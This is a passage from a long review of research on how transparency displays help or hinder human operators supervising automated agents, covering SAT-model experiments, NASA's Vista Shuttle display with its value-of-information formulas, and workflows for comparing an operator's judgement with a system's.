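| Levels 1 and 2 | The main motive behind its current plan, such as saving time or resources |
| Levels 1 to 3 | Its predictions, including the resources it will use and the time to its destination |
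| Levels 1 to 3 with uncertainty | Auras around the diamonds and triangles to show how unsure it is about them |

Icons for the plan, the motive and the predicted outcome are together in the upper left corner so that a soldier can see them all at a glance.

The squad icon may be the most useful element for catching errors, because the soldier can see at once if it shows everyone taking cover when they are walking. The robot's motive is harder to check. If the motive icon indicates that the robot is trying to save time, the soldier can judge whether that is the right priority, but not whether the chosen route is faster.

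A display can convey an agent's reasoning through the look of existing symbols instead of a separate icon. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell for choosing among several uncrewed vehicles on a map. The size of each vehicle's symbol shows how soon it could reach the target, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. A nearby vehicle without the right sensor would appear large but faint, so the operator could see why the agent had passed over it.

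In the experiment, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot. When the screen showed forecasts, they understood the robot's reasons better than with levels 1 and 2 alone, and they predicted its actions better than with either of the simpler versions. They also trusted it more, and their workload did not differ between versions. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further improvement. The gains in awareness were small, with the screen version accounting for only about 6% to 7% of the variation in scores (η² of 0.06 to 0.07).

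Even these gains are hard to interpret. The version with forecasts displayed the robot's arrival time and future resource use, so its users could presumably read some of the answers about the robot's future off the screen. A better score then shows that they read the display, but not that they would notice a wrong forecast. The gains were also in awareness of the robot, and an operator has to keep track of the surroundings too.

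An earlier version of the screen did less well in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015). The researchers divided 45 students into three groups, who saw status only, status and reasoning, or status, reasoning and forecasts. They identified which questions every group could answer from its display. They expected awareness to improve with each level, but found no significant differences. With about 15 people per group, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

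### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence that a combined display helps people reject wrong advice. In the experiment, college students directed a team of simulated uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and its recommendation was sometimes wrong. Each student used three displays. One gave only basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the most detailed one also showed projections and their uncertainty, using text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map.

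Adding the reasoning increased correct use of the agent's recommendation by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding projections and uncertainty increased correct rejection by a further 14%, but correct use by only a further 2%. Neither response times nor workload increased.

The passage that the National Academies quote from the paper leaves it unclear whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. If the students rejected half of the wrong recommendations at first, an increase of 12% would take them to 56% if it is relative and 62% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the students accepted more right advice and rejected more wrong advice, so they were not simply agreeing more, and on average their d′ must have risen. In the 2024 experiment on transparency and confidence, by contrast, the more transparent display increased only the acceptance of right advice.

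The most detailed display added projections and uncertainty at the same time, so the result does not show which of them helped. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two separated. Performance was again best with everything on the screen, and workload again did not rise, but participants now took significantly longer to respond. The developers' review suggests that participants needed the time to read and process the additional information. The layout may also have contributed, because Stowers and colleagues had moved much of the information from the map to a separate panel below it, where it appeared as text and sliding bars.

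### When one more detail does harm

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would check an agent's suggestions more carefully if it gave its reasons. The agent, RoboLeader, suggests new routes for a convoy of three vehicles. In earlier work, people had become complacent when it was highly autonomous. One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. A second group also saw the reason, for example "Dense fog ahead". A third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

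When participants had information only about their current route, giving the reason for RoboLeader's recommendation reduced complacency and improved their choice of route without increasing their workload. Adding the age of the information produced results similar to giving no reason. Participants also reported more trust in RoboLeader with the least and the most detailed messages than with those that gave the reason without the age of the information, so designers relying on trust ratings alone would have chosen a less effective display.

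The age of a report matters because fog seen an hour ago may have cleared. But "1 hour" is ambiguous, and participants had to work out what it implied for the route while doing several other tasks. A message such as "fog reported an hour ago, may have cleared" would have left them less to work out, though the experiments did not test one. Control-room displays have the same problem when they show only a time stamp beside a reading and the operator has to decide whether the reading is too old to use.

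In another experiment, participants had information about both the current and the suggested route, and RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency overall. People who had rated themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the rest only when the reasons were on the screen. People who can compare the routes themselves probably need the agent's reasons less, just as operators with good judgement gain less from a confidence figure.

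### Nuclear crews

Licensed operators are a harder test of these displays, because they have a whole plant to look after and habits formed over years. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the entire plant.

Two of the experiments concerned automation that controls individual components. An interlock, for instance, may stop a pump from starting while the valve that feeds it is closed. When an operator presses the start button, a transparent display shows her that the interlock is active, whereas without it she sees only that the pump doesn't start. Making such automation visible appeared to improve the crews' performance in both experiments.

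The other experiment used software that took control of the plant and carried out procedures, with its own displays to show the crew what it was doing. These displays did not bring the same benefits. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that the principle extends from component-level automation to agents.

One possible explanation is that an interlock has few states and its display shows the operator something she already wants to know, while software that executes a procedure has a plan, a history and a next step, which she has to follow over time. Another is that the experiment put this information on dedicated displays, and the crews might have benefited if it had appeared next to the equipment the software was operating. The result isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

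MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software, resembles the automation in the two successful experiments because it performed one function on one part of the aircraft. COSS, the diagnostic aid from the leak example, falls somewhere in between. It takes no actions for operators to follow, but its diagnosis draws on many components and changes as readings come in.

### Ship navigators

In 2024, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues reported a more favourable result for agents in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

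More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made their awareness worse, but with enough transparency they understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple. This is encouraging because supervisors most need help in complex situations.

However, the navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when its reasoning was also on the screen. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise care in time-critical applications. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) review 100 studies of autonomous ships and find that unsafe actions by human controllers are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when navigators have the least time to read. Van de Merwe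 and colleagues also measured whether navigators understood the system, which is necessary for catching a bad manoeuvre but does not guarantee it.

### Army aviators

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, found that a transparent display did harm. In the study, 24 Army aviators performed a standard set of four simultaneous tasks that stand in for the demands of flying. Adaptive automation, guided by a model of the aviator's workload, could take over some of the work. The researchers varied whether the display showed what state the automation was in and why, and whether the automation took over by itself or only with the aviator's agreement. Each aviator completed all four combinations.

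| Outcome | Effect of the transparent display | Effect of asking for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (η² = 0.35), with poorer multitasking and system monitoring | Depended on the display |
| Situation awareness | Lower comprehension and projection (η² = 0.29) | Better comprehension across handovers (η² = 0.58) |
| Trust | No significant effect | Better-calibrated reliance and less needless monitoring (η² = 0.34) |

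The opaque display with voluntary handovers was the best combination overall, and the transparent display with forced handovers was the worst. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default in demanding Army aviation, with transparency in selected phases of flight or on request.

The effects are large, but the sample of 24 people was small and the tasks were a simplified version of flying. The result also depends on what the display explained. The automation acted on an estimate of the aviator's workload, so its reasons presumably concerned that estimate. Knowing why the software took over one task does little to help the aviator with the other three tasks. An operator deciding whether a leak diagnosis is right does need the reasons for it, but the experiment did not test that kind of decision.

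### Why the workload results disagree

Considering workload and time together helps explain the differences between these studies. In Stowers and colleagues' experiment and in the one with ship navigators, people with more to read took longer but reported no more effort. The aviators could not take longer because their tasks ran continuously. Reading about the automation took time away from their other tasks, which raised their workload and worsened their performance.

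If this is right, an experiment that lets people work at their own pace can hide the burden a display adds. If a display adds four seconds to each decision, that takes up about 7% of an operator's time when she makes one decision a minute, and 27% when she makes one every 15 seconds. A study that reports workload ratings without response times may therefore miss most of the burden of a more detailed display. Mercado and colleagues measured both and found no increase in either, so extra information does not always take extra time. It can save time if it replaces a calculation the operator would otherwise do in her head.

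### What the reviews found

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies for Australia's defence science organisation. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some experiments further information made it worse. Response times and workload mostly did not change. Only the study with the supply-carrying robot measured situation awareness.

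The findings on uncertainty conflicted most. According to Bhaskara, trust increased in Mercado and colleagues' experiment only when the display included uncertainty, whereas with the robot it increased before uncertainty was added and did not increase further afterward. Mercado and colleagues' participants also found the display easier to use when it included uncertainty, while Stowers and colleagues' participants found theirs harder to use. Yet Stowers and colleagues' participants performed best with that display, so people's opinion of a display is evidently a poor substitute for measuring how they perform with it.

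A later review by Wickens and colleagues (2022), cited by the National Academies, was more positive. It examined 15 studies and found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop problems, in which people perform poorly after watching automation instead of doing the task themselves. The National Academies committee accepted that transparency has benefits, but noted that the displays studied showed very different kinds of information, and asked for research on which kinds are most valuable in real time.

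These conclusions are compatible, because transparency can help on average across 15 studies even when a particular addition, such as the age of RoboLeader's information, does harm. The average is therefore of little use to a designer deciding whether to add one more item to a crowded screen.

### The dispute over the model

Skraaning and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that the displays built on the SAT model actually follow it, or that displays that follow it have the effects it predicts.

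They object that display designers put the same kind of content at different levels. Displays from the laboratory that developed the model differ from one another in this way, and even within a single display, content that belongs to one level appears at another or at more than one. They note that Bhaskara and other colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in 2020.

The model's levels are not applied consistently. The 2014 report by Chen and colleagues lists an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. The robot's level 1 screen includes the strongest influence on its reasoning, although the model places reasoning at level 2. The model places uncertainty about projections at level 3, but the auras on the robot's screen show uncertainty about what it perceives now. In Boyce and colleagues' version for the same robot, level 2 added regions on the map that would help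 or hinder it, whereas in the later version level 2 added an icon for the robot's motive.

Which level an icon belongs to matters to anyone trying to generalise from the experiments, though a soldier using the robot would not care. If one experiment finds that level 2 helps and another finds that it doesn't, the two may have tested different things under the same name.

Skraaning and colleagues are also critical of the reported effects. Task performance sometimes improved as predicted and sometimes did not follow the expected pattern across levels. Workload effects were mostly weak and not significant. Trust effects were compelling in some studies, but in Mercado and colleagues' experiment they appeared only in particular blocks of the data. Several of the main studies included no results on situation awareness, although the model is named after it. Of those that did, the robot study found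 small effects and a 2020 experiment by Guznov and colleagues found none.

Two years earlier, the model's developers had argued in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that work with the robot, RoboLeader and the planning agent showed the model to be an effective tool for building shared understanding and well-calibrated trust. They attributed RoboLeader's failure to the ambiguity of the extra detail, not to a fault in the model. They conceded that the original version might not be enough for complex military settings, and extended it so that the human also shares goals, reasoning and expectations with the agent, and each side keeps track of who is responsible for what.

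The 2014 report contains a further defence of the model. If the levels are separate aspects and not all of them are always necessary, a display with two levels can sometimes work as well as one with three without contradicting the model. This is a fair point, but a model that is compatible with improvement, no change or harm at each level does not predict much. It works better as a checklist of things for designers to consider (status, reasons and forecasts) than as a theory of what will happen when they add them.

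In 2014, Chen and colleagues did not expect operators' trust to rise with transparency, but in 2015, Boyce and colleagues, with Chen among them, predicted that it would. The 2018 review then presented higher trust as one of the benefits of transparency. Higher trust is a benefit only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it, so trust ratings cannot support the model unless researchers also compare them with how often the agent was right.

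Extending the model to two-way communication does not resolve the criticism either. It adds kinds of information before anyone has settled what the original levels contain, which makes the model harder to test. Two-way communication may still be good design, because an operator who sees that an agent is working from an outdated assumption needs a way to correct it.

### A test that could settle more of it

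Most of the experiments on the model added the levels in a fixed order, with status first, then reasoning, then forecasts, so the displays with forecasts always showed more information than the others. The experiments with the robot and the planning agent did not include a display that showed status and forecasts without reasoning, although Chen and colleagues had suggested that combination for urgent situations.

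A better experiment would always show the status and switch reasoning, forecasts and uncertainty on or off independently, giving eight displays. Researchers could estimate the effect of each addition by comparing the four displays that include it with the four that do not. They could also check whether, for example, reasoning helps less when forecasts are already shown. They would have to define reasoning and forecasts in advance, and include enough wrong conclusions from the system to test whether operators reject them.

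The main obstacle is the number of wrong conclusions needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct rejections from 60% to 72%, each comparison needs about 240 wrong conclusions with the addition and 240 without it. Thirty operators could provide this if each faced 16 wrong conclusions, two with each display. Judgements by the same person tend to be alike, however, so the real number would be somewhat higher. If the system is right 75% of the time, 16 wrong conclusions mean 64 scenarios per operator. A student making quick choices between two plans can finish these in an afternoon, but a licensed operator in a full nuclear simulator would need more than ten hours, at ten minutes a scenario.

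## Choosing what to show without overloading the operator

Every item on a screen takes time to read, even if it is correct and relevant. In the RoboLeader experiments, adding one detail to the agent's reasons cancelled their benefit. A designer must therefore judge whether each item is worth the operator's time. In the 1990s, engineers working on displays for NASA's Space Shuttle derived formulas for making this judgment.

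### How extra information does harm

The simplest harm from showing too much is delay, because people mostly take in information one item at a time. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, cite experiments in which people worked more slowly as the amount of information grew, and faster when someone filtered out the irrelevant parts. They also cite a classic estimate that people can consider five to nine items at once, and a later study that found a limit of about two when there were many distractions.

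An operator may also stop reading. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), one participant reported that users often read only the first sentence of a long text, and another said that too much explanation led to more confusion. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that people weigh the effort of understanding an explanation against the benefit they expect from it.

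Skipping a long explanation may be reasonable in most cases. If a system is right 95% of the time and its explanations reveal half of its errors, only one explanation in 40 will reveal an error. But an operator who stops reading explanations for this reason will miss that error.

### When people could see how a model worked

Extra information can also draw attention away from the fact that matters. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a model. In the first, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and some people also saw its formula. The two-fact formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000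 for each square foot.

This pricing formula badly overvalues a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw only the prediction, although seeing the formula might be expected to help them notice the error. A second experiment, with lower prices and 750 new participants, gave the same result.

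Seeing the two-fact formula helped people anticipate the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model without its formula. Following the predictions more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, so understanding the model better did not help them use it better.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula kept people from noticing how unusual the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, they showed half of the 800 participants a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula corrected the price less if they didn't get the message. People who got the message corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference for them.

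The researchers attribute the problem to information overload, but the formula in the fourth experiment used only two facts. Misdirected attention may be a better description. The formula encouraged people to think about bathrooms and floor area, while the mistake came from ignoring the number of bedrooms. The experiments did not track where people looked, so they don't show which explanation is right. The first two experiments did show some sign of overload, because people who saw the eight-fact formula made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

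In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and showing them the formula then did no detectable harm. They may have noticed the odd apartments while making their own estimates.

The red message is promising for control rooms, but the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual and why. A live system would need a separate detector for unusual readings, which would miss some of them and flag some normal ones.

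### A theory of the "transparency paradox"

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose a mathematical theory of why the same explanation can help in one situation and do harm in another. They assume that processing information gradually wears down a person's sense of control over the decision, which they call autonomy, A. It changes over time according to

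dA = μ(I) A dt + σ A dW

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

Here I is the amount of information, on a scale from 0 to 5, and dW is a random fluctuation whose size depends on σ. The trend, μ, falls as information increases. With the values chosen for μ₀, β and γ (0.10, 0.05 and 0.01), autonomy tends to rise when I is below about 1.5 and fall above that. A person stops using the system when autonomy reaches a lower limit, which depends on working memory. At an information level of 4, someone with average working memory would stop after about 25 minutes.

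The paper compares three policies in simulations. Adjusting the information to the person's current autonomy gave an average decision quality of 7.8, compared with 6.4 for maximum information and 4.1 for none. Even with the adaptive policy, 47% of the simulated people stopped using the system.

The paper contains no new data from people. Its simulations use the theory's own equations, so they can confirm the calculations but not the theory. The paper also assumes that a moderate amount of information is best, by using a formula for decision quality that rises and then falls as information increases. With the stated values, that formula peaks at an information level of about 3.5, although the paper's results put the best level at 2. Margondai and Mouloua write that tests with people are under way.

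In one of the earlier human studies cited, physicians achieved 55% performance with explanations of how a model works in general, and 81% to 87% with explanations of individual predictions. But the two kinds of explanation differ in content as well as in the effort they require, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overload.

The theory's recommendation to give people more information as a deadline approaches would be risky in a control room. It is based on the idea that time pressure makes information more valuable. But during a leak, each second spent reading also delays the response, and the theory doesn't account for the harm from that delay.

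### The Vista project

Delay was a serious concern for the flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion from Mission Control in Houston. They watched two large engines, used for major changes of orbit, and three banks of smaller thrusters. If something went wrong during a burn (an engine firing), they had to decide whether to continue, halt the burn or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while halting too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or make them miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere.

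The engineers' main screen was crowded with data from all five systems, and they had to call up other screens to see trends. The Vista project began in 1991 to improve on this. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe it in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* as a collaboration between NASA and two Rockwell organisations.

Vista diagnoses faults with a Bayesian network, which links possible causes to the readings they would produce and gives a probability for each link. The network covers faulty sensors as well as faulty engines. For example, if a sensor shows an increase in something that can only decrease, the sensor has probably failed.

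When the probability of a fault passes a small threshold, Vista lists the possible faults in order of probability. It also lists the available actions in order of expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Operators need both lists because the best action may be a precaution against a less likely fault.

Each of the five systems has its own panel, which normally shows a compact summary. If Vista detects a possible problem with the left engine, that engine's panel expands to show more data. The panels keep the same arrangement, so the engineers always know where to look. The level of detail also depends on the phase of flight, such as a critical burn or coasting in orbit.

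Engineers can also use the fault list as an index to go from a suspected fault to the relevant trends. The early Vista systems could also rank faults by the expected loss from delaying their review, so an unlikely fault that could quickly destroy an engine might come before a more likely one that can wait. Engineers can still open any of the data manually.

*Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes how the team developed the first prototype into a workstation for Mission Control. The second version, Vista-II, went into service in 1993 and interpreted live data from the Shuttle. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they do not compare the decisions engineers made using Vista with those they made using the old screens.

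### The value of showing a reading

For the third version, Horvitz and Barry developed a measure called the expected value of revealed information (EVRI). The computer already has all the readings, so EVRI estimates whether showing one of them would lead the operator to a better action.

Let E be the readings on the screen, H₁, H₂ and so on the possible faults, and u(A, H) the value of taking action A when the fault is H. The operator chooses the action that looks best from what she can see:

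A*(E) = the action A with the highest Σⱼ u(A, Hⱼ) p(Hⱼ | E)

The computer then values that choice using all the readings:

V(E) = Σⱼ u(A*(E), Hⱼ) p(Hⱼ | all readings)

The value of showing an extra reading, e, is the improvement:

EVRI(e) = V(E + e) − V(E)

If the reading does not change her choice, its value is zero.

Suppose the engine from the earlier example is in the middle of a burn. The falling pressure means either a leak or a faulty sensor, and the operator can continue or halt:

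| | If the sensor is faulty | If there is a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the burn | 100 | 0 |
| Halt the burn | 60 | 80 |

If p is the probability of a leak, continuing is worth 100(1 − p) and halting is worth 60(1 − p) + 80p. These are equal when p is 1/3, so the operator should halt if p is higher than that. At 40%, for example, a faulty sensor is more likely than a leak, but halting is still better.

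With no readings on the screen, the operator knows only that 20% of such cases are leaks, so continuing looks better than halting, at 80 points to 64. But the likelihood calculation with all three readings puts the probability of a leak at 60%, which makes continuing worth 40 points and halting worth 72. Any set of readings that leads her to halt is therefore worth 32 points. The last column of the table subtracts 3 points for each reading she has to look at.

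| Readings shown | Probability of a leak from these readings | Choice | EVRI | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Continue | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature | 11% | Continue | 0 | −3 |
| Flow | 27% | Continue | 0 | −3 |
| Temperature and flow | 16% | Continue | 0 | −6 |
| Pressure | 67% | Halt | 32 | 29 |
| Pressure and temperature | 50% | Halt | 32 | 26 |
| Pressure and flow | 75% | Halt | 32 | 26 |
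| All three | 60% | Halt | 32 | 23 |

Showing the pressure alone is best. The flow reading was critical for the diagnosis because it broke the tie between the two explanations. But the operator doesn't need it to decide to halt, since a 50% chance of a leak is already more than enough reason.

Horvitz and Barry call the version in the last column the net expected value of revealed information (NEVRI). They replace u(A, H) with u(A, H, t(E)), where t(E) is the time it takes to read what is on the screen, instead of applying a fixed penalty for each reading. This is more realistic because delay usually does more damage when there is a leak than when a sensor is faulty. Delay can also change the best action. If it reduced the value of halting a leaking engine from 80 points to less than about 27, continuing would become the better choice.

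### Modelling the actual operator

NEVRI assumes that the operator draws the right conclusion from whatever she sees. Horvitz and Barry considered this a suitable assumption for Mission Control, where only experts made live decisions, but not for trainees. For them, they proposed the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), which uses the probability that this particular operator will take each action:

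D(E) = Σᵢ p(Aᵢ | E) Σⱼ u(Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t(E)) p(Hⱼ | all readings)

EVDI(e) = D(E + e) − D(E)

In the engine example, halting is worth 32 points more than continuing. EVDI is therefore 32 times the increase in the operator's probability of halting, minus the cost of reading. Suppose a trainee would react like this:

| Readings shown | Probability that the trainee halts | EVDI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 |
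| Pressure | 50% | 9.8 |
| Pressure and flow | 80% | 16.4 |
| All three | 60% | 7.0 |

The trainee benefits from seeing the flow reading, which an expert would not need. But the formula omits the temperature because seeing it would make the trainee hesitate, even though it is the only reading that points to a faulty sensor. A display designed this way selects evidence for its effect on the operator, which is a form of persuasion even if the recommendation is right.

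The formula also requires someone to predict how operators will react. To model what trainees would believe, the Vista team asked experts who trained flight engineers to remove from the expert diagnostic model the distinctions that trainees had not yet learned. To predict what trainees would do, the team tried assuming either that they choose the best action given their beliefs, or only that they are more likely to choose actions that seem better to them. Horvitz and Barry thought EVDI was promising for training but were concerned about how much modelling it required.

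### Simpler rules for choosing

An exact calculation has to compare every combination of readings. Three readings give eight combinations, but twenty give more than a million. Designers therefore need simpler rules, such as these:

| Rule | What the engine display would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | Pressure only | Omits the evidence for a faulty sensor |
| Highlighting | All three readings, with pressure in a bright colour | Saves less reading time |
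| Detail on request | The recommendation, with the readings one click away | The operator has to decide when to look |
| Adaptation to workload | Fewer readings when the operator is busy | She is likely to be busiest in an emergency |

The smallest sufficient set is the shortest list of readings that leads to the same action as all the readings. An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to estimate how much the delay from reading matters. Horvitz and Barry suggest combining the rule with an easy way to ask for more.

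To decide which readings to highlight, the software calculates how much worse the operator's choice would be without each one. The Vista team used this method to colour the most valuable readings in a prototype of the third version. Highlighting is safer than hiding readings because the operator can still see everything. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which highlights placed within the material reduced mental effort and helped people judge whether an AI system was right.

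Testing readings one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the engine has a second, independent pressure gauge that supports a leak as strongly as the first. The operator would still halt if one gauge were missing, so the software would give each a value of zero and highlight neither. But if both were missing, she would continue and lose about 71 points.

A similar error can occur when the software adds readings to the screen one by one. Two independent readings with likelihood ratios of 1.5 each would together raise the probability of a leak from 20% to 36%, enough to justify halting. Either one alone would raise it only to 27%, so the software would add neither. Testing related readings as a group avoids both errors.

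Adapting the display to workload is difficult. During an emergency, Vista adds detail about the failing system, but a rule that responded only to workload would remove it. A display can provide this detail and still limit the operator's load by expanding the panel for the failing system and shrinking the others. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, stress that an adaptive assistant also has to preserve the controller's authority.

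A display that responds to the operator's mental state has to measure that state. Margondai and Mouloua suggest using ratings, heart rate variability or the skin's electrical activity. They acknowledge that such monitoring raises privacy concerns, and that giving less information to people with lower working memory could be unfair.

### Letting operators ask for more detail

Showing detail only on request lets operators choose how much to see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this for model formulas, and the proposed display for air traffic controllers does it for the logic behind a plan. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that people might read information more carefully if they had chosen to see it. They used the Recommender, which helps people choose between two uncrewed vehicles and was also used in the 2024 experiment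 on transparency and confidence. This time, its advice was right 80% of the time.

Students worked with low transparency, with high transparency, and with a free choice between the two for each mission. In the first study, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds and then chose a level before seeing the advice. In the second, 88 students started with low transparency and could click for more at any time.

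| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Missions in which students chose high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Students who always chose it | 5% | 14% |

Students often didn't ask for the extra detail, although it appeared immediately and added little clutter. In the first study, they asked for it more often on missions they had rated as difficult. But they did not ask significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of high-risk missions, compared with 37% of low-risk ones).

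Letting people choose the level of transparency did not improve their decisions. In the first study, students accepted 88% of the right advice with low transparency, 92% with high transparency and 91% when they could choose. But their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) did not differ significantly between the three conditions. High transparency and choice mainly made them more willing to agree, as measured by response bias (c), which was −0.30 with low transparency, −0.48 with high and −0.42 with a choice. Neither study found a significant difference in how often participants rejected wrong advice.

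Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled these results with those of four earlier experiments on the same task. As in the 2024 experiment, high transparency raised d′, but only because students accepted more right advice. They did not reliably reject more wrong advice, which is probably the more important finding for operators who have to catch errors.

How students decided when to ask for details may help explain why having a choice did not help. Advice on a difficult mission is not necessarily wrong. If people ask for details in 41% of cases, regardless of whether the advice is wrong, they will see details for only 41% of the errors. In the first study, students could not have based their choice on the advice because they had not seen it yet.

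The researchers do not conclude that students asked too rarely. Students tended to ask about harder missions, so comparing their accuracy with and without the details would be misleading. Experts might also choose better, since the students were still improving with practice during the experiments. In an earlier study the researchers cite, people who could request information did so in 68% of trials. They were about as accurate as people who had to step through all the information, and they decided faster. Detail on request may therefore at least save time.

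### When the selector's model is wrong

The software that chooses what to show usually relies on the same model that made the diagnosis. If that model is wrong, the software may leave out the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

EVRI uses the system's own probabilities to value the operator's choice, and the recommended action is always the best one under those probabilities. A display therefore scores highest when it leads her to accept the recommendation. Showing a reading that leads her to reject it lowers the score, even when the rejection would prevent an accident.

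In the engine example, the system assumes that a steady temperature is half as likely with a leak as with a faulty sensor. If a leak in this engine nearly always raises the temperature, so that the true ratio is 0.1, the odds of a leak are 1/4 × 8 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3, a probability of 23%. Continuing is then worth 77 and halting 65. The system still calculates a probability of 60%, recommends halting and shows only the pressure. The operator sees the pressure falling and halts. She may know that a leak would have raised the temperature, but she can't see on the screen that it stayed steady.

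Showing the temperature as well would use 3 points of reading time but save about 12 points whenever the model was wrong in this way and the operator noticed. It would be worthwhile if this happened in at least a quarter of cases, or in one case in twelve if reading it took only 1 point. It may therefore be right to leave out contrary evidence in an extreme emergency, but the case for doing so weakens quickly when there is more time.

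Horvitz and Barry recognised that their diagnostic models could be incomplete or inaccurate. Their research goal was for later versions to estimate how reliable their conclusions were and when a person was likely to understand a situation better than the system did. Engineers using Vista could open any data manually, but this helped only if they knew which reading to look for.

One remedy is to reserve a place on the screen for the strongest evidence against the recommendation, whatever its calculated value. Designers can also check how large an error in the model would have to be to change the decision. The system puts the odds of a leak at 1.5, and the operator should halt if the odds are above 0.5. Halting is therefore the wrong choice if any one of the likelihood ratios is more than three times too high. Readings whose ratios could plausibly be that inaccurate should stay on the screen.

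Operators should also see some raw data that the selector doesn't control. When the Recommender's chart left out rain, students could still see it on the map, which did not depend on the Recommender's calculations. If the Recommender had also chosen what the map showed, it might have left the rain out there too.

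## Comparing the system's assessment with the operator's own

An operator who has formed her own view of a situation may notice that the system's conclusion is wrong even when the display leaves out the evidence against it. If she and the system disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so she has a reason to look further. But this works only if she did not get her view from the system.

### What a comparison needs

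Suppose the coolant loss can only be a leak or a failed pump seal. The system is right 90% of the time, the operator is right 80% of the time on her own, and their errors are independent. They agree in 74% of cases, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time. The other 26% of cases contain 80% of the system's errors, so a disagreement is a good reason to check the system's conclusion. But the system is still right in 69% of disagreements, so a disagreement alone doesn't justify overruling it.

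Suppose the operator adopts the system's diagnosis half the time. The operator and the system will agree in 87% of cases, but their disagreements will include only four out of ten of the system's errors. She therefore has to record her assessment before she sees the system's, because nobody can tell how much of an assessment made afterwards is her own.

She also needs access to the data the system used. Without it, she can't tell whether their assessments differ because the system used data she hasn't seen or because one of them misinterpreted the data. However, if both assessments rely on the same drifting gauge, they will probably agree and both be wrong. She should therefore have at least one source that the system doesn't use, such as a report from a technician near the pipe.

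Finally, the display has to show where the operator and the system disagree. In the engine example, an operator who thinks a leak would nearly always raise the temperature puts the probability of a leak at 23%, compared with the system's 60%. The display should mark the temperature as the one reading they interpret differently, so that she knows what to investigate and doesn't have to work out the reason from "system: leak, operator: faulty sensor" alone. She could give her own assessment without entering numbers by marking each reading as strong or weak evidence for either diagnosis.

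### Who judges first

| Workflow | What happens | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator first | She records a diagnosis, then sees the system's | Her view is her own | It takes time, and she may defend her first answer |
| System first | She reads the system's diagnosis, then looks at the data | She can act quickly | The diagnosis may influence how she reads the data |
| Both at once | The data and the diagnosis appear together | Nothing is delayed | She may never form a view of her own |
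| Evidence without a recommendation | She sees the system's evidence and draws her own conclusion | She has to think about the case | She has no conclusion to compare with hers |

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several studies in which people who saw an AI system's explanation before making up their minds became anchored, meaning they stayed too close to the system's answer. Asking people for their own judgement first should prevent this, but it may also make them less willing to accept good advice.

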